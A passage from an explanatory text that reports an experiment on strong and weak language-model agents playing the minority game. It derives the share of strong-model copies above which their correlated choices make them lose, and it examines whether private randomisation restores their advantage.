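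Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested more directly whether copies of a strong model hinder one another. Eleven agents repeatedly played the minority game. Some ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the rest ran the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw the recent winning sides and its own record.

Suppose that each weak agent leans towards the Harbour, going there with probability ½ + ε, and that each strong agent goes to the Terrace with probability q to avoid the crowd. If f is the share of strong agents, the two pulls cancel when

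$$f^* = \frac{2\epsilon}{2\epsilon + 2q - 1}$$

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, this share is a quarter. The strong agents usually win below this share, but above it they make the Terrace the more crowded café and lose unless they can split up between the two.

In the experiment, a single Gemini Pro agent had a small and noisy advantage over the Flash-Lite agents. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. The advantage disappeared when Pro agents made up a share of about 0.13, close to the predicted 0.14. With so few agents, though, the prediction could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25.

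This does not show that the strong model was outwitting the crowd, because six copies that choose the same side are a majority of eleven and lose whatever their reason. A control in which the shared rule ignored the crowd also produced the reversal. The evidence that Gemini Pro predicted the crowd's choices was weaker than the evidence that its copies tended to choose the same side. Unlike Sinishaw's one-round players, these copies had separate records that they could have used to split between the two sides, but they did not do so.

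Chong and colleagues also gave each agent a private random number every round. In their model, enough randomising restores the advantage, but the amount needed rises with the share of strong agents. With the values above and half the agents strong, each strong agent would have to make more than two-thirds of its choices by coin toss. In the tests, the random numbers lowered the correlation between copies at two of the three shares but did not restore the advantage. Few choices in the logs followed the number.
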